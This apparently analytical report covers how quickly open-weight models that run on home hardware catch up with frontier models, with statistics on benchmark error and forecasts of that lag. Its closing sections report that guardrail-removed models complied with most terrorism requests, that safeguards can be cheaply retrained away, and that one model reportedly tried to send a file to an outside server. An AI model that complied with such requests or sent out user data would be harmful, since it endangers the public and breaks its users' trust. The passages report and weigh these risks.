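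Artificial Analysis claims that Qwen4-35B-A3B leads all models below 150 billion parameters. This doesn't show whether it is better than Flash-Next, which exceeds that size when its table is included. The estimate of 26 to 30 on version 5 suggests that Flash-Next was already ahead. Which model is better also depends on the task. In the table, the starting model is Qwen3.8-27B on the card and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the larger machine. All scores are for uncompressed models.

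| Gain in B from the Qwen4 release, compared with early September | 24 GB card | 128 GB machine |
|---|---|---|
| AA Index, version 5 | 5 points | probably none |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 19.6 points | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | no comparable score | none |

The same release brought a large gain on the larger machine and little or nothing on the smaller one. A gaming computer with plenty of RAM may also benefit. If Flash-Next's experts are stored in ordinary dual-channel RAM, memory bandwidth limits the model to about 24 tokens a second, so a computer with a 24 GB graphics card and 128 GB of RAM could probably run it at an acceptable speed.

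### How large the errors are

Many of these gains are no larger than the errors in the scores. Part of the error comes from the small number of tasks. A model that can solve half of all tasks of some kind will score a little above or below 50% on any particular sample. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column below shows how far apart two scores near 50% on independent samples must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

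| Test | Tasks | Standard error | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9 points | 22 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 17 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 points | 12 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4 points |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | 3 points |

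Artificial Analysis runs several of the small tests three or five times. Repeating them averages out the luck of a single attempt, but the tasks stay the same, so a model that happens to suit those 40 questions keeps its advantage.

A composite index is steadier than a single test because it averages many tests. If a model scored 20% on every part of version 5, the standard error of the total would be about 1.4 points, or 2 points for the difference between two models. Qwen4's five-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B would then have a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Rounding can add as much as one more point of error, since a published gap of five can be anything between four and six.

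Changing the reasoning setting can affect a score more than switching to a new model does. Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, scores 35 on version 5 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 at its highest setting and 18 at medium. The drop is larger on some tasks, such as healthcare, where the model loses 11 points. The firm also lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow, which few owners have time for at home.

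The effect of prompts and software on scores varies. Qwen3.8-27B's full-precision DeepSWE scores differ by up to 3.5 points between testers who used different agent software. The two published GPQA Diamond scores for gpt-oss-20B differ by 9.5 points, which is more than a typical three-month gain. Epoch AI says that developers' own scores also tend to be slightly high, but doesn't say by how much.

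Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is harder to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the ability of hosted models from many benchmarks, then tracked the price of a fixed level of ability. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination kept the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6, when the whole estimated decline was 0.73. The measured pace of improvement can therefore be badly wrong even when the ranking is right, because pace depends on the distances between models.

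### Why the best of many scores is too high

B is the highest of several noisy scores, so it favours models that were lucky. Suppose that several models could each answer exactly 65% of all questions like those in GPQA Diamond. Each model's score would have its own random error, and the highest score would be the record. The table shows how far above 65% that record would be on average.

| Equally good models tested | 198 questions | 1,000 questions |
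|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |

If testers score two such models at the start of a period and ten at the end, the record will rise by about three points even though no model is any better. Trying several compressed copies, prompts and reasoning settings has the same effect, because each attempt is another chance of a high score by luck.

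These figures are upper estimates. In practice, all models answer the same questions, so an easy sample raises every score and doesn't help one model beat another. Contenders also differ in ability, so fewer of them are close enough for chance to change their ranking.

The bias is still large enough to matter in the published scores. Eight models in Epoch AI's table, released between January and June 2025, scored between 62% and 68.9% on GPQA Diamond. Eight equally good models with independent errors would typically spread over almost ten points. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus held the record among them, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was the best. A record set by luck also makes progress over the next few months look slow, because a better model may fail to beat it.

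### A protocol for a short window

Retesting the old model alongside the new one avoids most of these errors. The following steps would give a usable answer for two dates three or six months apart.

1. **Fix the machine and the running conditions.** Write down the graphics card, RAM and disk, the memory available to the model, the context length, the minimum speed and the longest acceptable wait for the first token. Do this before looking at any results.
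2. **Choose one file for each model.** Use the compressed copy that its owner would really run on that machine, and record its exact format and the software version. A full-precision score from the developer isn't a substitute.
3. **Set a budget for each answer.** A limit of 5,000 tokens treats both models alike in length. A limit of two minutes gives a faster model more tokens, which is closer to what the owner experiences. Either is reasonable, but they can produce different winners.
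4. **Pick the challenger on old questions and measure it on new ones.** Published scores are good enough for choosing a candidate. Its luck on those tests doesn't carry over to fresh questions, so the new score is free of the bias from picking a maximum. The fresh questions should be private, or newer than both models.
5. **Run both models on the same questions**, with the same prompts, tools and grading. If time allows, run each question more than once.
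6. **Report the paired difference with an interval**, including when the interval contains zero.
7. **Repeat the comparison for other machines**, such as an 8 GB laptop, a 16 GB card, a 24 GB card and a 128 GB computer. The old best model may be a different one on each.
8. **Keep the files, the questions and every answer.** The winner becomes the old model in the next comparison, and whoever runs that comparison will need to test it again.

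The pairing in steps 5 and 6 makes a small test much more informative. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the new model answers correctly, and c the number that only the old model does. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the old model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 96, a gain of 8 points. Treating these as two unrelated scores gives an interval from −2 to 18 points, so the new model may not be better. Suppose also that both models solved 70 of the questions, only the new one solved 26, and only the old one solved 10. Comparing the models question by question narrows the interval to between 2 and 14 points, because the questions that both models solve, or both fail, no longer add noise.

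Detecting smaller gains takes more questions. If the two models disagree on 18% of the questions, as they do in this example, a test needs about 560 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points. Without pairing, it would need about 1,500.

A home computer can handle 560 short questions. At 5,000 tokens per answer, they would take Qwen3.8-27B about 18 hours on an RTX 3090 and Qwen4-35B-A3B about six. Agent tasks take much longer: Qwen3.8-27B needs 43 minutes to generate its output for an average AA Index task, so 560 such tasks would take more than two weeks. An owner who mainly wants an agent will have to use fewer tasks and accept a wider interval, or rent faster hardware to run the same compressed file.

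### Could anyone notice a change of pace?

Measuring whether progress has sped up is harder than measuring a gain, because it means comparing two uncertain rates. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method, the basis of the ECI, could do this for AI in general. In simulated data where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, they could reliably detect the change within two to three months. They also applied the method to real data from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

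In the simulation, the pace changed on a single date. Ho and colleagues point out that a real acceleration might be more gradual and need other methods. Real releases also come in bursts, even at the frontier. In Epoch AI's later data, the best ECI score rose by 0.3 points between 17 August and 17 November 2025, and by 5.9 points in the next three months. The long-run average is 3.5 points per three months.

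The frontier has sped up once during the period that local-model records cover. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose by 3.8 points, or about 3 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. The first sign of the change was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, about two years of progress at the old pace. At the time, nobody could tell from the scores whether this was a single advance or the start of a faster trend.

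There is much less data on local models. Epoch AI's list has 54 models released between January and early August 2026, but only three are open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The list doesn't include Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which set the GPQA Diamond records on a 24 GB card in those months. Epoch AI says its benchmark data favour models near the frontier, and small models rarely qualify.

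The three listed models have 90% intervals five to six points wide. If local models improved as fast as the frontier, they would gain 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. Assuming independent errors, the difference between two models with such intervals is uncertain by about 4 points either way. A three-month gain would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero, while a six-month gain would usually be visible. Detecting a doubled pace would take about six months, even with well-tested models at the start and end of that period.

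Counting records doesn't detect an acceleration any sooner. Suppose an observer announces an acceleration whenever at least two new records are set on a 24 GB card in three months. At the 2023–2025 rate under the 28-billion cap, this rule would give a false alarm in 25% of three-month windows. If records began arriving twice as often, it would miss the change in 43% of windows.

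## Will the improvement continue, and what does it mean for misuse?

B, the best score on a fixed machine, can't fall while the owner keeps a working copy of the old model, even if a government bans it. But B can stop rising if new releases no longer beat the old ones or developers stop publishing models small enough for the machine. The old model also slowly becomes less useful, because its training data doesn't cover later events or software.

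At first, a stall would look like an ordinary wait between records. From 2023 to 2025, models of up to 28 billion parameters set seven records in 22 months. At that rate, any one wait has a 5% chance of lasting more than nine months. At the 2026 rate of five records in eleven months, a wait has the same chance of lasting more than six or seven months. A spring or summer without a new record is therefore weak evidence of a stall, while a full year without one would be strong evidence.

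### Developers may keep their best models

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the largest model of its new generation, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters and contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights Alibaba published. However, Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3 Max closed (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). On launch day, a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, reported that small and medium-sized models would come out one after another. The smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B followed as an open release 18 days later.

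The owner of a gaming card loses nothing directly when a flagship model stays closed, because the model would be too large to run on the card anyway. Qwen4-Max, for example, would take up about 1.5 TB at 4.9 bits per weight. Alibaba can still use it as a teacher for its own small models. Other developers lose more, because they can't build on its weights.

Nobody knows yet whether publishing small models and selling access to large ones is a stable business. A product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu told an interviewer that open releases made the company famous and brought in paying customers, and that without them Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service. Cheung and Wang also cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which technical staff wanted to publish everything and managers wanted more revenue from hosted access. Stanford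 HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of such strategies uncertain. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment and subsidised computing.

Progress on home machines also depends heavily on Alibaba, which made four of the five record-holders of 2026. Without Alibaba's models, the best scores reported for this size in 2026 would be lower, but still well above those of 2025.

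| Test | Best local score in 2026 | Best without Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2% (Qwen3.8-27B) | 84.3% (Gemma 4 31B) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7% (Qwen3.8-27B) | 51.2% (Muse Glimmer 30B) |
| DeepSWE | 61.8% (Qwen4-35B-A3B) | 48.2% (Inkling 2 Mini) |

The last column may overstate how much the best models would have improved without Alibaba, because other developers, including DeepSeek, have built record-setting models on Alibaba's open ones.

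### Licences and government restrictions

A licence can restrict what people do with a model without stopping them from downloading it. The House committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms matter more to companies and rarely affect someone running a model at home. The licence also affects a model's treatment under the EU's AI Act, as Constantin notes for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

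The chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), its main recommendations are to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, require companies to record which models their products contain, and start an American open-weight programme. None of these measures would stop a private person from downloading a Chinese model. The bar could reduce Chinese developers' income and their reasons to publish, and the American programme could add new competitors for the record.

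In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models it found to be stealing American intellectual property, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. But Cheung and Wang argue that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

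Restrictions from Beijing could matter more to home users, because Chinese companies make most of the best local models. Cheung and Wang describe growing support in China for "tiered governance". Under one legal scholar's proposal, developers would only have to register basic models, but frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers could not, in principle, publish models that bear on national security. None of this was law by August 2026, but the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

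Small models would probably fall into the lowest tier at first. They would stay there if the government defined the tiers by parameter count, but if it defined them by ability, small models would eventually move into higher tiers as they catch up with older large ones.

### How much a parameter can store

Even if releases continue, a model of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record the facts. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times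 less per parameter, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. It measured memorisation by how many fewer bits were needed to write down the strings with the model's help. If a set of strings takes 1,000 bits to write down, but only 400 with the model available, the model has memorised 600 bits. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with a range of 3.5 to 4. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the model could memorise.

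The exact limit depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when memorising random labels. The table applies each figure to a model with 30 billion parameters, about the size that fits on a 24 GB card.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 21 billion bits (2.6 GB) |
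| Random labels | 0.8 | 24 billion bits (3.0 GB) |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 30 billion bits (3.8 GB) |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 60 billion bits (7.5 GB) |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 108 billion bits (13.5 GB) |
| Random strings, top of the range | 4 | 120 billion bits (15 GB) |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than the lowest figure in the table. One of the invented biographies contains about 48 bits of facts besides the name, so 60 billion bits would cover roughly a billion people.

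The first row is the most relevant to home users, who usually run 4-bit files, but it may be too pessimistic. Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ, a method from 2022, to compress models they had filled with facts. A model with spare capacity, or one compressed with a better method, may lose less.

Real models of this size still miss many facts that are in Wikipedia, partly because their training text is full of other material. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the model saw each fact 100 times. Marking the useful text with its source cut the loss to a factor of two. Better training data could therefore improve a small model's factual memory somewhat before the model reaches the limit.

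A model may also store a fact but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and separated this failure from never having stored the fact. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Reasoning before answering reduced this to 11% or 12%. Small models also failed to store many facts. The share not stored was 85% at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning improved recall more in weaker models, such as Qwen3-32B, than in stronger ones. An owner can therefore get somewhat better recall from the same number of parameters, but the answers will be longer.

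Reasoning has no comparable known limit, because a general method takes up the same space no matter how many problems the model solves with it. Li compared models released at different times, holding size constant, and found that scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

The storage limit is therefore unlikely to stall B on coding or mathematics soon, but it could keep B nearly flat on tests of rare facts. Some tasks need both reasoning and rare facts, since a model can't apply a legal rule or a chemical property it has no access to. Designs like Qwen4's lookup table may let a machine hold more facts in slow memory.

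### Two ways to forecast when an ability becomes local

One method takes the date when a frontier model first had the ability and adds the usual lag:

local date = frontier date + lag.

The other starts from an open model that already has the ability and estimates how long it will take to shrink:

local date = release date + h × log₂(N / N_H).

N is the number of parameters in the existing model, and N_H is the largest number that fits on the machine. The constant h is the time it takes for the number of parameters needed for a given score to halve, about 3.5 months according to the densing law.

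GLM-5.2, for example, was about level on the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. With the lag of 7 to 10 months estimated from public tests, a model that runs on a 32 GB RTX 5090 would reach that level between October 2026 and January 2027. The 11 to 14 months estimated from private tests would move this to between February and May 2027.

The second method compares GLM-5.2's size with what the card can hold. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, and the card holds about 47 billion at 4 bits with a 20,000-token context. The model has to shrink by a factor of about 16, which is four halvings, or 14 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so this method's estimate is August 2027.

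The second method gives a later date mainly because it counts all the parameters of an MoE model, although GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of them per token. A common rule of thumb estimates the size of an equally capable dense model as the square root of the total parameters times the active parameters, which gives 173 billion. Shrinking from 173 billion to 47 billion takes less than seven months, which moves the estimate to about the end of 2026, within the first method's range.

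On that index, both methods predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Qwen3.8-27B matched GLM-5.2 in August 2026, five months after GPT-5.4 was released, and it fit on the card with memory to spare. Local models may take longer to match GLM-5.2 on other tests.

### Testing two published forecasts

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk given in mid-2026, Osman (2026) predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 within about 18 months, or by late 2027. Osman, who runs a company that helps people use models on their own hardware, based the prediction on the densing law and called it conservative. By the formula above, the number of parameters needed to match GLM-5.2 would fall in 18 months from 744 billion to 21 billion, less than half of what the card can hold.

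On the Artificial Analysis index, the prediction came true more than a year early. But Osman didn't name a test, and the result depends on which one is used. Osman's example of fast progress is Qwen3.6-27B, which came out two or three months after Qwen3.5-397B and beat it with 14.7 times fewer parameters. The densing law predicts a factor of less than two over that time. Yet the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning, according to the published write-up of the talk.

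If "GLM-5.2-class" includes all the facts that GLM-5.2 could store, the prediction may never come true. Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply that MoE models can store 1.5 bits per parameter, which would give GLM-5.2 a capacity of 1.1 trillion bits. The card's entire memory holds 275 billion bits. GLM-5.2 probably stores much less than its limit, so a small model might still match it on the facts people usually ask about.

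Saagar Pateder forecasts that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which was at the frontier in June 2026, will run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. The first method, using its full range of 7 to 14 months, gives January to August 2027 for a 24 GB card. Fitting the model into 16 GB would take another two or three months at the densing law's pace, which moves the estimate to March to November 2027.

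The second method needs the size of Fable 5, which Anthropic has not published, so the table covers three possible sizes. The calculations assume that 16 GB of memory holds a model with 21 billion parameters, after leaving room for the cache and overhead.

| Assumed size of Fable 5 | Shrinkage needed | Time at 3.5 months per halving | Local date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 48× | 19 to 20 months | January 2028 |
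| 3 trillion parameters | 143× | 25 months | July 2028 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 476× | 31 months | January 2029 |

Pateder's date fits a model of about 10 trillion parameters, or one of 1 trillion if progress slows so that each halving takes nearly six months.

The first method is the better guide to test scores, because the measured lags already reflect how fast models have shrunk and it doesn't require guessing a closed model's size. By that method, Pateder's forecast looks cautious. But most of the lags were measured on short questions, and local models are further behind on long tasks and rare facts, so a model that matches Fable 5's exam scores in 2027 could still fail at much of the work Fable 5 can do.

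Both methods assume that developers keep publishing small models and that the test stays the same. The first also assumes that the lag stays roughly constant and should be measured from the frontier model's public release. The second assumes that the densing law holds for the ability in question, although the law came from base models and short tests. Neither forecast accounts for new restrictions that could stall progress.

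### Why safety researchers and governments follow the lag

When a hosted model turns out to be harmful, its developer can change it or switch it off. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not change or switch off the copies people had already downloaded.

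A hosted service can also check who its users are, watch for misuse and block dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can turn off any separate filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make the process more expensive.

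Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports a test of this problem in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). Testers asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two versions whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Ordinary models were not reliably safe either. Across all 27 models, about a third of the answers gave more help than a web search would. The safest models included both open and closed ones.

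The lag gives defenders time to prepare. After a frontier model gains a dangerous ability, defenders may have some months to fix software, strengthen checks on suppliers or train staff before anyone can run a similar model without supervision. How long they have depends on the attacker. A criminal group that can rent or buy servers needs only a large open model. A person working alone may have to wait for a version that fits on a home machine, where running it leaves no account or log with a provider.

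Cyberattacks show how short this time can be. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. The House committee reports that by September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. If that ability takes about seven months to reach a home machine, as one level of general ability did in 2025, it will arrive in spring 2027. If Zhipu's model is about as large as GLM-5.2, the size-based method gives a date near the end of 2027.

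A lag of a few months between models may not be enough when defenders are slow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, faster updates would help more than a longer lag.

The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Even if it stayed at six months forever, open models would keep becoming more capable. CNAS (2026), an American policy institute, therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

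### The case for open weights

Open models also have large benefits, which critics of unrestricted release often acknowledge. Hadley calls open models one of the most valuable developments in the field because they let organisations control costs, keep data private and run capable systems under their own country's laws. Researchers can also examine and modify a model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that open weights also let start-ups and schools use technology that a few companies would otherwise control.

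Running a model locally can also reduce some risks. Stan reports that when the AI company Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model attempted to send a file to a Beijing server. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can prevent uploads by keeping the computer offline. Customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider with everything they send.

The danger also depends on how capable the model is. In a joint test by the British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American systems. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too large for a home computer, so a local model would probably do worse. Small models also recall rare facts poorly, which may limit some kinds of misuse, although search and reference documents can partly make up for this.

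Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI changes the threat much. They argue that it makes existing activities more efficient without transforming them, and that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology. Hadley agrees with most of this but replies that a local model without safeguards is cheap and simple too. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI helped with operations, but this doesn't show how many of the people involved would have failed without AI, or how many used open models.

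Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A company can search its own confidential code for flaws without sending it to anyone, and a hospital can do the same on a network with no outside connection. Defenders can also use frontier models, which are stronger and become available first. Large organisations with staff who can act on the results benefit most. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and a small business that never installs updates gains little from a model that finds flaws.

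Stopping the release of all small models would therefore give up most of the benefits to privacy and competition, while attackers with money could still use the large models already available. A more targeted option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and in one, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. Filtering is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because retraining can't easily bring out knowledge the model never learned. Filtering is much harder for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw in order to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit.

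Özcan and colleagues propose stricter release conditions for more capable models. For such a rule to work, developers would have to test the model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a version of the model to perform malicious tasks, and decided to release gpt-oss after concluding that this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Comparing a new model with those already available is a standard that weakens with every release, because each model raises the level of danger that the next one can match.
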